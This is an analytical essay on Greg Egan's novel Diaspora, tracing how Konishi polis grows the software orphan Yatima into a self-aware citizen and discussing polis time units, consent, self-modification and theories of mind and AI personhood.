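# Software-born citizens and chosen self-modification in Greg Egan's Diaspora

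## What kind of society does Diaspora describe?

*Diaspora* is a science fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. It begins in 2975, when most people are conscious programs that run on buried computers. They have bodies only if they want them, and they can edit their own minds. Some of these people once had bodies, and some are the children of other programs. A very few, including the main character, Yatima, have no parents because automatic software grew them from a partly random string of code.

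Egan was born in Perth in 1961, took a degree in mathematics and worked as a programmer before he began writing for a living in 1992. Orion/Millennium published *Diaspora* in London in September 1997, and HarperPrism published it in the United States in 1998. Part of the book is older. AustLit, a database of Australian literature, records that Egan adapted it from his story "Wang's Carpets". The *Works Online* page of Egan's website lists the story's first publication as 1995, in *New Legends*, an anthology edited by Greg Bear. *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), the novel's opening chapter, follows the growth of Yatima's mind from its first line of code. The British magazine *Interzone* published the chapter in the same month as the novel, and it is now free on Egan's site.

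SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* entry lists *Diaspora* as the last volume of a "Subjective Cosmology" sequence. Egan says on his website that no such series exists, and newcomers can start with this novel. It includes a twelve-page glossary, which most of them will need.

### Three peoples

By 2975 humanity has split into three groups. The largest by far is the citizens, self-aware software minds with full rights in a polis. A polis (from the Greek for "city-state") is a community of such minds that share hardware and a charter stating its aims and attitudes. The polises belong to the Coalition of Polises. Yatima's home, Konishi polis, lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra, with backups all over the solar system. A citizen of Konishi may have one parent, or two, or twenty. An orphan like Yatima has none, and comes from the conceptory, the program that grows new minds there.

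Fleshers, the humans who still have biological bodies, divide mainly into "statics," who keep close to the ancestral form, and "exuberants," who have used biotechnology to change themselves, sometimes drastically (Yee, 2000). These changes have gone so far that fleshers of different kinds have trouble communicating (Publishers Weekly, 1998). The ancestors of one exuberant people, the dream apes, bred out the capacity for speech. Near the ruins of Atlanta, a community of "bridgers" alter their own minds to form a chain of intermediates between strains that could not otherwise communicate.

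A gleisner is a software mind, much as a citizen is, but it lives in a humanoid robot body and thinks at ordinary human speed. Gleisners believe that a mind should deal with the physical world directly and as it happens, and they find the citizens remote and self-absorbed. Most gleisners live in space, and in chapter 1 they use a laser to nudge an asteroid off a path that might have brought it to Earth in three hundred thousand years. Kirkus Reviews calls the gleisners a tiny minority and the fleshers "equally rare".

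Publishers Weekly calls the citizens, who are the majority in this society, artificial intelligences, while Kirkus Reviews calls them humans who exist as digital personalities. Egan told Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, that they are "a major branch of our descendants", and chapter 1 supports him. The founders of Konishi made their first mind seeds, the codes from which the polis grows its citizens, by translating human DNA. When Yatima's half-built mind learns the word "person" from the polis library, it attaches the word to citizens' icons and to what they have in common with pictures of fleshers and gleisners, so the first language a Konishi mind learns includes all three peoples as persons.

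The polises have so many citizens because of the Introdus, the mass migration of humans into them that began in the late 21st century. Egan uses the same word for the nanomachines that carry it out. They take a living body apart while recording the state of the brain, leaving only a software mind. An image in the library shows a naked figure dissolving under a grey swarm. Egan describes the figure as calm, presumably to suggest that the process is voluntary.

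### Scapes and pronouns

Citizens meet in scapes, shared virtual spaces where distance and gravity apply only as far as the software enforces them. The first scape Yatima finds is a paved square under a burnt-orange sky, where liquid silver from a fountain turns into small winged pigs that dive back into the pool. A citizen appears in a scape as an icon, an image of vis own choosing that can be a stained-glass figure one moment and a black silhouette the next. Each icon also gives off a tag, which is data that Egan compares to an odour and which serves as a signature no one else can forge.

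Scapes can show real events as well as imaginary ones. When the gleisners move their asteroid, dozens of groups of citizens gather to watch in a scape that reproduces the event, with tags on the rock giving its mass, spin and chemical composition. Sandberg (1997), in *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, a review he posted a month after the novel's publication, described the settings as "seamless blends between physical and virtual reality". He also noted that the characters argue over whether physical reality matters at all.

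Most citizens have no gender, and Egan refers to them with pronouns he took from the New Zealand writer Keri Hulme. "Ve" stands for he or she, "ver" for him or her, "vis" for his or her, and "verself" for himself or herself. For example, Yatima redesigns vis icon when ve likes, and Inoshiro, a slightly older friend, makes fun of ver for it. Egan had already used "ve" for asexual humans in his 1995 novel *Distress*, as Charnock points out in notes on a discussion of gender in science fiction.

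For almost all of chapter 1, Egan calls the orphan, a growing mind, "it". He changes to "ve" only once the conceptory has found that the mind is self-aware. Before that point, though, the orphan notices a strange "fourth citizen" in the scape but does not yet recognise this figure as its own icon. The narrator already calls the figure "ve". The citizens who talk to the orphan use both words, so the narrator draws a sharper line between thing and person than they do.

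### Polis time

The polises count time in tau. One tau is one subjective second for a citizen running at full speed. In the period of the novel, full speed is about 800 times the speed of a flesher's mind, so a tau lasts about 1.25 milliseconds by an ordinary clock. Larger units take the usual metric prefixes.

| Unit | For a citizen at full speed | By an ordinary clock |
|---|---|---|
| tau | 1 second | 1.25 milliseconds |
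| kilotau (a thousand tau) | 17 minutes | 1.25 seconds |
| megatau (a million tau) | 11.6 days | 21 minutes |
| gigatau (a billion tau) | 31.7 years | 14.5 days |
| teratau (a trillion tau) | 31,700 years | 40 years |

Egan's figures are fairly consistent. Chapter 1 is dated 15 May 2975 and also gives the time as a little over 23 trillion tau. The count began in January 2065, so a tau averages about 1.23 milliseconds over those 910 years. The exception is when Inoshiro tells Yatima that three hundred thousand years is ten thousand teratau, which works out at 0.95 milliseconds per tau. At 1.25 milliseconds per tau, the answer would be nearer 7,600 teratau. Inoshiro is explaining something to a small child and is probably rounding.

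These ratios shape the society as much as the lack of bodies does. Yatima's unfinished mind comes across a live feed from a drone approaching lions on the African savanna, but the piclooks frozen, and the mind gives up on it after a few tau. By then it has built up a vocabulary of ten thousand words in just under half a megatau, or about ten minutes of real time. The conceptory makes an orphan every teratau or so, which is about forty calendar years, or thirty thousand years to a citizen running at full speed. If the rate has held since 2065, there have been about two dozen orphans in all.

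Citizens can slow themselves down or stop altogether until some date or event, and in one polis they think so slowly that they can watch the continents drift. But a citizen who wants to talk with a flesher has to slow down by a factor of 800, so for every day ve spends talking, more than two years pass for the friends at home.

### The story

In Chapter 1, Yatima's mind grows and becomes a citizen. Yatima and Inoshiro then borrow two abandoned gleisner bodies and visit the bridgers of Atlanta, where Orlando Venetti and Liana Zabini take them in. Twenty-one years later (nearly seventeen thousand for a citizen at full speed), a gleisner astronomer named Karpal finds that two nearby neutron stars are about to collide, millions of years earlier than predicted, and that the burst of gamma rays will strike the Earth. Yatima and Inoshiro go back to warn the fleshers but meet "suspicion and disbelief",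 according to the plot summary on Greg Egan's website. Some people survive, but the burst ravages the planet. Known physics can't explain why the stars collided so early. To find out why, and whether it could happen again, the citizens of Carter-Zimmerman, a polis devoted to studying the physical universe, make a thousand copies of their polis and send them to the stars, which is the diaspora of the title. The rest of the novel moves between the copies, until the travellers find a message that an older civilisation left in the substance of a planet. It warns of a worse disaster to come, which they can escape only by leaving the visible universe.

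### What Egan takes for granted

All of this depends on the premise that software can be conscious. In the world of the book, a program of the right kind has experiences in the same sense that a flesher does, and nobody in the polises thinks this worth debating. Some software is not conscious, including the conceptory, which the first sentence of chapter 1 describes as non-sentient, and much of the machinery around the citizens.

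Egan deliberately left out the debate about living as software. In his earlier novel *Permutation City* (1994), people have only just learned to copy their minds into computers, and they suffer for it. The civilisation of *Diaspora* has lived as software for nine hundred years. Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe in a January 1998 interview that this time he wanted to take the idea "for granted and have some fun with the possibilities". He wanted being software to seem ordinary and having a body to seem strange.

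Egan also believed that software could be conscious. Later in 1998, he told Carlos Pavón that computers with the same built-in tools, flexibility and breadth of education as human beings would be just as conscious, though he thought getting there might take a century or more. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued in two books that no computer could ever be conscious. Egan answered that Penrose had been misled by comparing the most primitive computers with the most sophisticated brains. Egan may be right about that, but rebutting Penrose gives little reason to believe that a computer could be conscious, and *Diaspora* does not give one either. One reviewer had complained that the novel skips the philosophical problems of copying a personality. Egan told Pavón that this complaint might be reasonable, since every novel has to stand alone, but that he had covered the subject too often in other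 stories to want to go over it again.

The reviewer's complaint concerns a second assumption, that the mind that comes out of the Introdus is the same person as the flesher who went in. This is easy to confuse with the first assumption, that a software mind is conscious. Only the first has to be true for Yatima, who has always been software, but both have to be true for a flesher who uploads. If the second is false, the nanomachines kill everyone they touch and put a stranger with the same memories in the polis. Sandberg observed that only one of the main characters has ever had a biological body, so for most of the cast the second assumption matters less than a reader might expect.

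### Two questions of consent

If software can be conscious, someone can wrong it. Egan had this in mind at the time, and told O'Keeffe he worried that people might produce conscious software before they knew it and make it suffer greatly without noticing. Konishi's citizens, by contrast, know that the conceptory creates persons, and they let it create some of them partly to try out codes whose effects no one can predict. A new mind cannot consent to its own creation, because it does not exist when the decision is made. Its parents might consent on its behalf, but an orphan has no parents.

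Citizens can change their own motives directly by installing an "outlook", a ready-made package of values and tastes. Egan told Russell Blackford in 2009 that the ways in which software people could manipulate themselves seemed to him "logically unavoidable". Under the rules of the polis, only the citizen may reprogram vis own exoself, the software shell around vis mind, so every such change formally has the citizen's consent. But the citizen who consents has different values from the one who lives with the result, and if the change is large enough, it is not obvious that the first can consent on behalf of the second.

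The thousand copies of Carter-Zimmerman raise both questions at once. A citizen who joins the expedition agrees once, and a thousand copies of that citizen set out as a result. Unlike an orphan, each copy remembers agreeing to the process that created it.

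## How does the conceptory grow a mind without parents?

An orphan begins as a mind seed of a billion six-bit fields, about 750 megabytes in all. Six bits allow 64 values, so each field holds one of 64 instruction codes. DNA also has 64 codes, called codons, because cells read genes in groups of three letters and each letter can be one of four. A billion codons contain three billion letters, roughly the length of the human genome. Egan seems to have deliberately matched the seed's dimensions to those of the human DNA that Konishi's founders translated into the first seeds.

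A shaper is a subprogram of a few dozen consecutive instructions that builds or alters one piece of the growing mind. Each of the fifteen million shapers works on material that others have already changed.

### The map of the seed

The founders wrote a programming language, also called Shaper, to recreate in software the way an embryo grows a brain. They copied only the broad functions and ignored the biochemical details. The translation lost some of the variety in the human genome, so Konishi started with a smaller pool of traits than the fleshers had. It also had no guide to what a change in the code would do, because the old maps of DNA no longer applied. The polis had to change the seed to avoid stagnating, but careless changes would put its children's sanity at risk.

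The conceptory's job is to find out which changes are safe, and it records the results in maps. The simplest map shows the billion fields as lines of latitude and the 64 codes as lines of longitude. Each seed is a path that zigzags from the top of the map to the bottom, picking one code for each field.

In some fields, only one code leads to a working mind, and the map shows it as a small island that every path must cross. Egan calls these infrastructure fields, and they build the architecture that all citizens share. Trait fields have several safe codes whose effects the conceptory knows. Some drastically alter a citizen's temperament or taste, while others matter less than the creases on a flesher's palm. In the remaining fields, called indeterminate, the conceptory has only ever used one code, which the map shows as a mountain peak sticking out of cloud. Nobody knows what the other 63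 would do.

A child with parents partly takes after them. For an orphan, the conceptory sets each trait field at random from the safe codes, then picks a thousand indeterminate fields and gives each a random code too. Daniel LoPilato's *In Praise of the Info Dump* describes Yatima as "a random combination of archived human genetic traits". This is fair to the trait fields but leaves out the thousand indeterminate fields, which are the reason the conceptory makes orphans.

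Once the conceptory has picked its thousand fields, the number of ways to fill them is 64 multiplied by itself a thousand times:

64^1000 = 2^6000 ≈ 10^1806

For comparison, physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. The conceptory could never try every combination, and it has tried very few. In the 23 teratau since the polises began counting time, Konishi has made about two dozen orphans, who together have tested at most about 24,000 new codes. The simple map has 64 billion squares. Testing even a million of them would take a thousand orphans, about forty times as many as Konishi has made.

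Even a healthy orphan shows only that a thousand new codes work together in one mind, alongside one particular set of traits. One of those codes might still do harm in a mind with different codes or traits. The simple map can't show this because it treats each field separately. The conceptory also keeps far more elaborate maps, many times larger than the seed, and presumably records there how fields affect each other.

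The effect of a new code depends on how millions of shapers interact, and usually the only reliable way to work it out is to carry out every computation that the altered seed would carry out. This prevents the conceptory from safely testing most new codes in a simulation first. The novel's main premise is that software can be conscious, so a complete simulation of a mind is a mind, and the test would create the person before the conceptory could use the results to decide whether to do so. Egan writes that the effects could "rarely" be predicted, so some changes must be simple enough to foresee. For the rest, the conceptory can only grow the seed and watch, ready to stop if something goes wrong.

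### From a string of code to a network

The conceptory grows a mind in a womb, a virtual machine (software that behaves like a computer) whose only purpose is to run mind seeds. The womb's memory works like a three-dimensional space with a number stored at every point. The seed's first shaper fills this space with a regular wave, like rows of identical sand dunes. A second wave crosses the first at an angle, then a third, and by the fortieth the pattern is irregular. The waves make places differ from one another so that later instructions can depend on where they run, but nothing like a mind exists yet. The womb then follows the seed's instruction to scatter a hundred copies of the seed across the space.

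In the second iteration, the womb reads all hundred identical copies, which at first do the same thing. Then each copy reaches an instruction to jump ahead to the next field that lies beside a certain shape of ridge in the surrounding data. Because the ridges are in a different place for every copy, each one jumps to a different part of its own code and triggers different shapers, which prepare for the growth of a different region of the mind.

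Embryos develop in much the same way. An embryo's cells all carry the same genome, and chemical signals determine which parts of it each cell uses. Egan's example is an insect pupa, where different doses of a protein produce a head, a thorax or an abdomen.

By the eighth iteration there are a hundred trillion copies, consistent with a hundredfold increase in each of the first seven (100^7 = 10^14). Stored separately, they would take up 75 zettabytes. Since they are identical, it would be more efficient for the womb to store one copy and a hundred trillion bookmarks pointing to it.

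Most copies continue to carve detail into the landscape. Others start running "shriekers", short loops of code that send pulses along the highest ridges, which have by now joined into a network with a trillion junctions. In the unfinished parts of this network, almost every track still connects to every other. The pulses are meaningless, some regular and others more or less random, but other shapers use them to find out which connections are worth having. The shapers keep a junction if enough pulses arrive there at the same moment, and dismantle it otherwise. They extend a track if pulses keep running into a dead end.

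Many other polises skip this process and assemble new citizens from standard parts. Parts made separately may clash, and then something outside the mind has to adjust them until they work together. In Konishi, the parts develop together, which resolves most mismatches along the way. But the infrastructure fields also give every Konishi citizen a few identical subsystems.

A mind that is grown is harder to repair than one assembled from parts. The conceptory can repair a damaged psychoblast in the womb, but a small repair may not fit with what has grown around the fault. A repair large enough to be sure of success would replace most of the psychoblast with copies of parts from healthy ones. The original psychoblast would then be gone, and Konishi would be assembling minds, as its neighbours do. Egan doesn't say how those neighbours learn whether a new part is safe, and they would seem to face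 the same problem as Konishi unless they never try new parts.

### Learning from the library

By the two-hundredth iteration, the orphan has two finished input channels, one for "gestalt", which conveys images and tags, and one for "linear", which conveys words. Egan calls them distant descendants of vision and hearing. The networks behind them that should make sense of the data have had no practice.

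A structure called the navigator controls what data comes in. At first it sends requests more or less blindly, and the first few thousand produce only error messages. Every psychoblast has an innate bias towards the polis library, without which the search would take millennia, and eventually one request brings back a picture of a lion and the word for it. The navigator requests the same picture repeatedly, until even the orphan's crudest change detectors stop responding.

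After this, competing drives push the orphan towards both novelty and recurring patterns. Novelty alone would lead it to noise, while repetition alone would keep it on a single image, such as a lion. Together, the drives make it prefer connected sequences, such as moving pictures and chains of cross-references, which keep changing but whose parts are related. The orphan understands none of this material, but its networks retain the regularities. It picks up the circle from suns, pupils and fallen fruit, for example, without retaining any particular sun.

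By the five-hundredth iteration, these regularities have produced ten thousand "traps". Each trap is a template for a single word or image and fires when its target turns up. Traps that often fire together form links. A picture of a lion then sets off the lion trap and primes the traps for the word "lion", for licking cubs and for chasing antelope. Some primed traps fire before their targets appear, and this is how the orphan begins to have expectations.

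A trap can only signal a match or a mismatch. By the thousandth iteration, the links between traps have grown into a network of their own, containing what Egan calls symbols, which can trigger each other without outside input. The lion symbol connects to everything the orphan has learned about lions, so the orphan can now think about lions when none are in view.

By the two-thousandth iteration, the symbols are competing for the output channels. The structure that will later address the orphan's speech to other people is still inactive, so its words reach no one. But the input and output channels are connected internally, so the orphan's words come back to it and it begins to hear itself think. Only a few symbols can get through at a time. When the orphan sees a scene full of birds, waving grass, dust and insects, it says "Lion chasing antelope." The navigator then cuts off the flow of new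 data, and the orphan replays the chase in its mind, without the details it has already forgotten.

At this stage the orphan has a short-term memory, some expectations and what Egan calls a simple stream of consciousness, but it does not know that it exists.

### The fourth citizen

Egan reports no new stage for the next three thousand iterations. Then the output navigator, which addresses the orphan's speech, becomes active. It has a built-in drive to find something that responds. The input navigator has long tended to connect to the library, and both navigators have a drive to settle on the same address, so that a citizen can listen and speak in one place. The orphan therefore talks to the library, which never replies. In response, the output navigator reduces the library's appeal, and the two navigators jump between scapes, polises and planets until they reach the square with the flying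 pigs.

The orphan gets its self from the people who answer when it looks for company. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, a survey of how novelists have imagined non-human consciousness, traces the orphan's individuality partly to the library's indifference. But the library's lack of response only leads the orphan to look for that company.

The first citizen the orphan speaks to says "Hello, orphan," and the orphan repeats the words. It goes round the square copying people's icons. By now it has an "infotrope", a structure that responds to gaps in the orphan's understanding and pushes it to fill them. The infotrope detects that each citizen has a constant tag, so the orphan tries copying one. The tag belongs to Inoshiro, who is furious, and the orphan is delighted, because nobody has ever paid it so much attention.

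Inoshiro's friends Gabriel and Blanca are more patient and turn the copying into a game. Each of the three says vis own name. Then they take turns pointing at one another and asking "Ve is—?" The orphan joins in and eventually gives the right name every time. Gabriel then points at the orphan.

The orphan looks behind itself and finds nothing. It moves its viewpoint back to see better, while its icon stays where it was. For the first time it sees that icon from outside, as a fourth figure next to the other three. It has no name for this figure, and the infotrope keeps trying to fill the gap. The orphan watches the fourth citizen fidget and change colour, and tries to make Inoshiro's icon change in the same way, but only the fourth citizen responds. When the orphan's viewpoint drifts back into place, the fourth citizen vanishes.

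Many animals treat their reflection as a stranger when they first see a mirror. The orphan makes a similar mistake, but it also models the stranger's mind. It forms a symbol for the fourth citizen, and because the figure's movements match the orphan's intentions so well, the symbol fills up with a summary of the orphan's own mental images and goals. The orphan's first model of a mind is therefore a model of its own mind, which it takes for someone else's.

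The symbol for Inoshiro then copies this machinery and tries it out. At first it predicts that Inoshiro will do whatever the orphan is planning, which never happens. After enough failures, the links to the orphan's own plans weaken and disappear, leaving a small model of a mind that can fit Inoshiro's actual behaviour. When Inoshiro dances about chanting that ve is an orphan and doesn't know how ve looks, the orphan suddenly sees that Inoshiro is imitating the fourth citizen.

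The orphan takes its name from a scene in the library, in which a flesher lifts a lion cub away from its dead mother and calls it "poor little Yatima." Yatima means "orphan" in Swahili. When Inoshiro later teases the orphan about having no name, it replies "Poor little Yatima." It also adopts the flesher's appearance, a tall figure with deep black skin and a purple robe. Egan attributes the orphan's taste in icons to a few dozen trait fields, reinforced or weakened by what it has seen, so its appearance already reflects some of the random choices that went into the seed.

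Blanca next teaches the orphan to follow people from scape to scape, by jumping around the square and leaving a tag that reveals vis next position. The orphan works out the code and gets there before ve does. By then it calls the fourth citizen "I" and "me", but Egan warns that this is only grammar.

### The mistake with the asteroid

Blanca uses the new game to bring the orphan to the scape where citizens are watching the gleisners deflect their asteroid. The orphan sees the crowd staring at the asteroid and guesses that they are waiting for it to jump at random, as Blanca did. The orphan can calculate that the asteroid will go straight on, but lacks the words to tell anyone, so it flies in front of the asteroid and leads it towards the crowd to show them the path.

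To do this, the orphan has to represent what the fourth citizen believes about other people's beliefs. The symbols for the other citizens quickly gain this ability too. Then the laser fires, a crater glows on the asteroid, and the rock's direction changes by a microscopic amount. The orphan was wrong about what the others knew, because they had come to see this change and knew all along where the rock was going.

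Inoshiro is angry. Gabriel asks, "Why does Inoshiro think you flew with the asteroid?" and the orphan answers that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks. The exchange sets Yatima apart as the only person whose thoughts the orphan can be sure of.

Before the last step, the orphan's symbol for Yatima contains a model of Yatima's beliefs, including beliefs about Inoshiro, Blanca and Gabriel. The orphan also has its own beliefs about those three, stored in their symbols. The two sets are identical, so the network discards the duplicate and connects the Yatima symbol directly to everything the orphan knows, as a programmer might replace a copy with a pointer.

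The orphan's symbol for Yatima now points to everything the orphan knows, including that symbol. For a moment the orphan thinks that Yatima thinks that the orphan thinks that Yatima thinks, and so on. Because the symbol is a pointer, the orphan needs only one model, which includes itself. If the symbol held a copy instead, each model would need another inside it, and the nesting could never be completed. The network then cuts the last redundant links, the regress collapses into "I am thinking", and Yatima says, "I know what I'm thinking."

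The asteroid helps explain why only one symbol changes this way. The orphan has just found out that its model of Inoshiro can be wrong, so it has to keep that model separate and correctable. Its model of Yatima's beliefs cannot differ from its own beliefs, so it has no reason to keep both.

All this happens quickly compared with what came before. The orphan began looking for company shortly after the five-thousandth iteration, and the conceptory finds the orphan self-aware on its 5,023rd check. If the conceptory checks once per iteration, the orphan became self-aware after about twenty iterations in company, having gained language but no self from five thousand iterations of growth and study. Company alone would not have been enough, since the orphan had only just grown the structures that let it look for any.

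### Did Egan take this from Minsky and Dennett?

Much of this resembles ideas in popular books on the mind from that period. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as made of many small agents, none of which has a mind of its own. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the brain has no central place where experience comes together for an inner observer.

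Egan's interviews do not show that he used either book. Neither man comes up in the five on his website, which run from Farr's in 1997 to David Conyers's in 2009. When Blackford asked what had led him to write about personal identity, Egan named the novelists Philip K. Dick and Stanislaw Lem and mentioned the neurologist Oliver Sacks's case studies. Karen Burnham exchanged more than seventy emails with Egan for her book about him. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Karen Burnham* (2021), she says that the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) seems to have given Egan many of his early story ideas. The list of references at the back of *Diaspora* is better evidence than the interviews of whether he used the two books.

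Resemblance is weak evidence of influence in any case. *Dennett vs. Egan, different horror levels, same ideas*, an essay on the blog curious notes, finds the final twist of Dennett's "Where Am I?" (1978) in Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) too, but doesn't claim that one led to the other. Two people who think the mind is a natural process and enjoy thought experiments will sometimes come up with the same one.

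The orphan's development closely resembles Minsky's account of the mind. Matthews describes Minsky's "proto-specialisms", more or less separate subsystems that each detect a gap between a goal and the state of the world and act to close it. Matthews doesn't apply the idea to the orphan, but it fits the navigators and the infotrope well. He also reports Minsky's view that consciousness gives us a way to resolve failures and inconsistencies. Similarly, the orphan's self takes shape in chapter 1 just after a bad mistake about other people.

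The match with Dennett is looser. When the orphan first hears itself think, Egan writes that it cannot give voice to "the whole pandemonium". In 1959, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge gave the name Pandemonium to a design in which many simple "demons" each shout when they recognise a pattern, and Dennett used the idea to explain how we choose our words. But Dennett also speculated that our ancestors learned to talk to themselves by first talking to others, whereas the orphan has been talking to itself for three thousand iterations before it meets anyone.

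Dennett's account of the self also fits the orphan only in part. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compares a self to an object's centre of gravity, which is real enough to be useful in physics but is not one of the object's atoms. The orphan has learned to narrate its own experience, but Yatima's self is one of the mind's parts, a particular symbol among thousands that the conceptory could presumably point to. This is closer to Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which symbols in the brain trigger one another and one of them stands for the self.

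### Does this explain consciousness?

A sceptic could accept every step of this account and still ask why any of it should feel like something. A folder on a computer can contain a shortcut to itself, and nobody thinks the folder is aware. The orphan's loop is far more elaborate, but it is not obvious why that should turn data into experience. Philosophers call this the hard problem of consciousness. Dennett's critics made much the same complaint about his book, joking that it was really "Consciousness explained away", as curious notes recalls.

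The usual reply is that the folder lacks nearly everything else the orphan has, including memory, expectations, wants and any idea of what anyone thinks of it. On this view, once a system has all of those and can notice and report its own states, there is nothing left to add. Explaining something this way doesn't make it an illusion. Egan told Blackford that his least favourite slogans about consciousness and the self are those that call them illusions. He said that people may have been badly mistaken about how the self works, but that doesn't show there is no such thing.

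I think this reply succeeds for the self but not for feeling. In Chapter 1, Egan gives a believable account of how a mind could come to have a self without anyone putting one in. But he never shows how pulses in a network become experience. He asks the reader to grant that they do, and the sceptic will say that this is the point in dispute.

He also leaves it unclear when the experience starts. Some theories Matthews describes treat consciousness as all-or-nothing, and others treat it as a matter of degree. One proposed sign that an animal is conscious is open-ended learning, the ability to keep combining what it perceives into new and more complex associations. Bees and octopuses would qualify. Its proponents had evolved animals in mind, so applying it to software is a stretch. If we do, the orphan probably qualifies around the thousandth iteration, when its symbols form. Egan gives it a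 stream of consciousness not much later. The conceptory, which tests for self-awareness, doesn't recognize the orphan as a citizen until about four thousand iterations after those first symbols.

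## When does the new mind become a citizen, and what does it gain?

When Yatima says "I know what I'm thinking", the conceptory runs its 5,023rd check of the orphan's mind against the polis's definition of self-awareness, and for the first time the mind meets every criterion. Yatima has not applied for citizenship and doesn't know there is a test. Until this check, the conceptory could have ended ver without anyone's permission. Soon afterwards, no software in the polis can alter ver without vis consent.

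The conceptory decides whether the orphan qualifies for citizenship by examining the structure of its mind, though Egan doesn't list the criteria. It ignores what the orphan says, which would be poor evidence because the orphan was saying "I" before it had any idea of itself. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes that an AI must have agency, self-awareness and a theory of mind, which is the ability to understand what others believe and want, to count as a person. The orphan acquires all three, with self-awareness last. Ward found the evidence on whether language models meet these conditions surprisingly inconclusive. The conceptory can judge the orphan more easily because it grew the mind itself and has mapped it after every iteration.

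Even a perfect map doesn't settle what counts as self-awareness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, points out that biologists discovered the main mechanisms of life without ever finding "the criteria for life", because life has no single essence. If self-awareness has no single essence either, Konishi's definition is partly a decision about whom to protect.

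### Keys and the exoself

Once the orphan has passed, the conceptory halts the womb, and Yatima's thoughts stop with it. The conceptory changes the womb to run independently and take instructions from the mind inside. It then makes Yatima a signature, a pair of numbers about a million digits long, one private and one public. (An RSA-2048 key, a common type on today's internet, has 617 digits.) It puts both numbers into the cypherclerk, a small structure in Yatima's mind that has been dormant until now, and sends a copy of the public one to the polis.

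Finally, the conceptory hands the womb over to the polis operating system, and the womb becomes Yatima's exoself. Yatima may reprogram it at will, and the polis lets no other software touch it. Egan compares the exoself to a cradle adrift in a stream, "unsinkable, except from within".

The conceptory does all this without asking, to a mind it has just found to be self-aware, so strictly speaking, Yatima's right to refuse begins slightly later than vis self-awareness. This is hard to object to, since Yatima feels nothing while halted and loses nothing by it.

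The keys let Yatima prove who ve is. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key unlocks it. When Yatima's icon starts emitting its new tag, Blanca picks a random number, locks it with Yatima's public key and sends it over. Yatima's cypherclerk unlocks the number, locks it again with Blanca's public key and sends it back before Yatima can wonder what is going on. If Blanca gets the same number back, the sender must have had access to Yatima's private key. Inoshiro had tried the same challenge on the orphan when it copied Inoshiro's tag, and the orphan could only say "Hello!"

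As Egan describes it, the exchange has a loophole. An impostor claiming to be Yatima could pass Blanca's challenge to the real Yatima as the impostor's own. Yatima's cypherclerk would automatically unlock the number and send it back in a form the impostor could read and use to answer Blanca. In 1995 the computer scientist Gavin Lowe published an attack much like this on a well-known protocol from 1978. Including the challenger's name in the locked message prevents the attack. Konishi may well do this, since a novelist has no reason to print the full protocol.

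### What the boundary rules out

Konishi's founders built the ban on intervening without consent into the deepest level of the polis, so Egan writes that it is no "mere custom or law". No program would let another citizen rewrite Yatima's mind by force, whereas laws against assault work mostly by punishing people afterwards.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, show what can happen to a software mind without this protection. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants her to be safe and useful, so when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including brainwashing, surveillance and confinement.

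Konishi's operating system would prevent the memory erasure and the brainwashing, and nobody could delete a citizen from outside. The company also deceives Emma, and the operating system would not prevent that, because a liar only has to talk to the victim. It also does not protect against physical damage to the hardware, so Konishi relies on backups for that.

### The right to madness and suffering

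The boundary can also prevent others from helping. A citizen who goes mad may be too damaged to authorise treatment, or even to choose to die, and could spend teratau (tens of thousands of subjective years) in confusion and pain. Vis friends might know and still be unable to do anything. Egan calls this "an inalienable right to madness and suffering" and says it is inseparable from the right to solitude and peace.

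Konishi's founders had good reason not to create a power to repair citizens' minds by force, even though this means that a citizen who goes mad and refuses treatment can't be treated. Hospitals treat unconscious patients without asking them, and many countries allow doctors to treat some psychotic patients against their will, under legal safeguards. But a program that could repair a citizen's mind by force could also change what the citizen wants, including whether ve objects to the repair, so whoever controlled it could control everyone. Someone would also have to decide who was mad, in a society where sane people may redesign their own personalities.

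A healthy citizen could presumably reduce the risk by instructing vis exoself, which obeys its owner, to watch for signs of madness and, if they appeared, restore an earlier saved version of vis mind. Egan mentions no such arrangement in chapter 1, but it wouldn't break the rule, because the citizen would have consented in advance. But if one of an orphan's thousand untested codes caused a breakdown an hour after the keys arrived, the new citizen would probably have left no instructions.

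This is why Konishi's citizens have programmed the conceptory to stop growing a psychoblast "at the first sign of dysfunction". The rule may end a psychoblast that would have recovered and might have had a good life, but one that became a citizen and later went mad might suffer for longer than human history, with nobody able to help.

The second mistake is so much worse that even a small risk of it can justify stopping. Suppose that the suffering of a trapped citizen is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary citizen's life is good, and let p be the chance that a damaged psychoblast ends up trapped. On these figures, stopping is the better bet whenever

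p × 1000 > (1 − p) × 1,

which is true for any p above about 0.1%. But this counts the end of a psychoblast only as the loss of a good life that it might have had. If the psychoblast is already someone with a claim not to be killed, the calculation leaves that claim out.

Bradley and Saad think that Emma's makers face this problem from early on. Many of the deleted copies never got beyond a "dysfunctional" stage, with little coherent thought, or a "quasi-functional" one that resembled dreaming or psychosis. The company can't claim self-defence, because copies in that state threatened nobody. Its most promising defence is that staying alive would be worse for Emma's kind than deletion, given everything else the company does to them. But then it can't also claim that the rest of its treatment of them is acceptable.

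Konishi is in a better position than the company because nobody there plans to hurt the new mind. But the polis is partly responsible for the danger. Its founders made it impossible to help citizens without their consent, so a damaged citizen is beyond help. The conceptory ends damaged psychoblasts partly to save them from this rule.

### Conscious but unprotected

At almost half a megatau, or nearly six days by its own time, the orphan already has what Egan calls "a simple stream of consciousness". For roughly another three thousand iterations, the conceptory may still end it.

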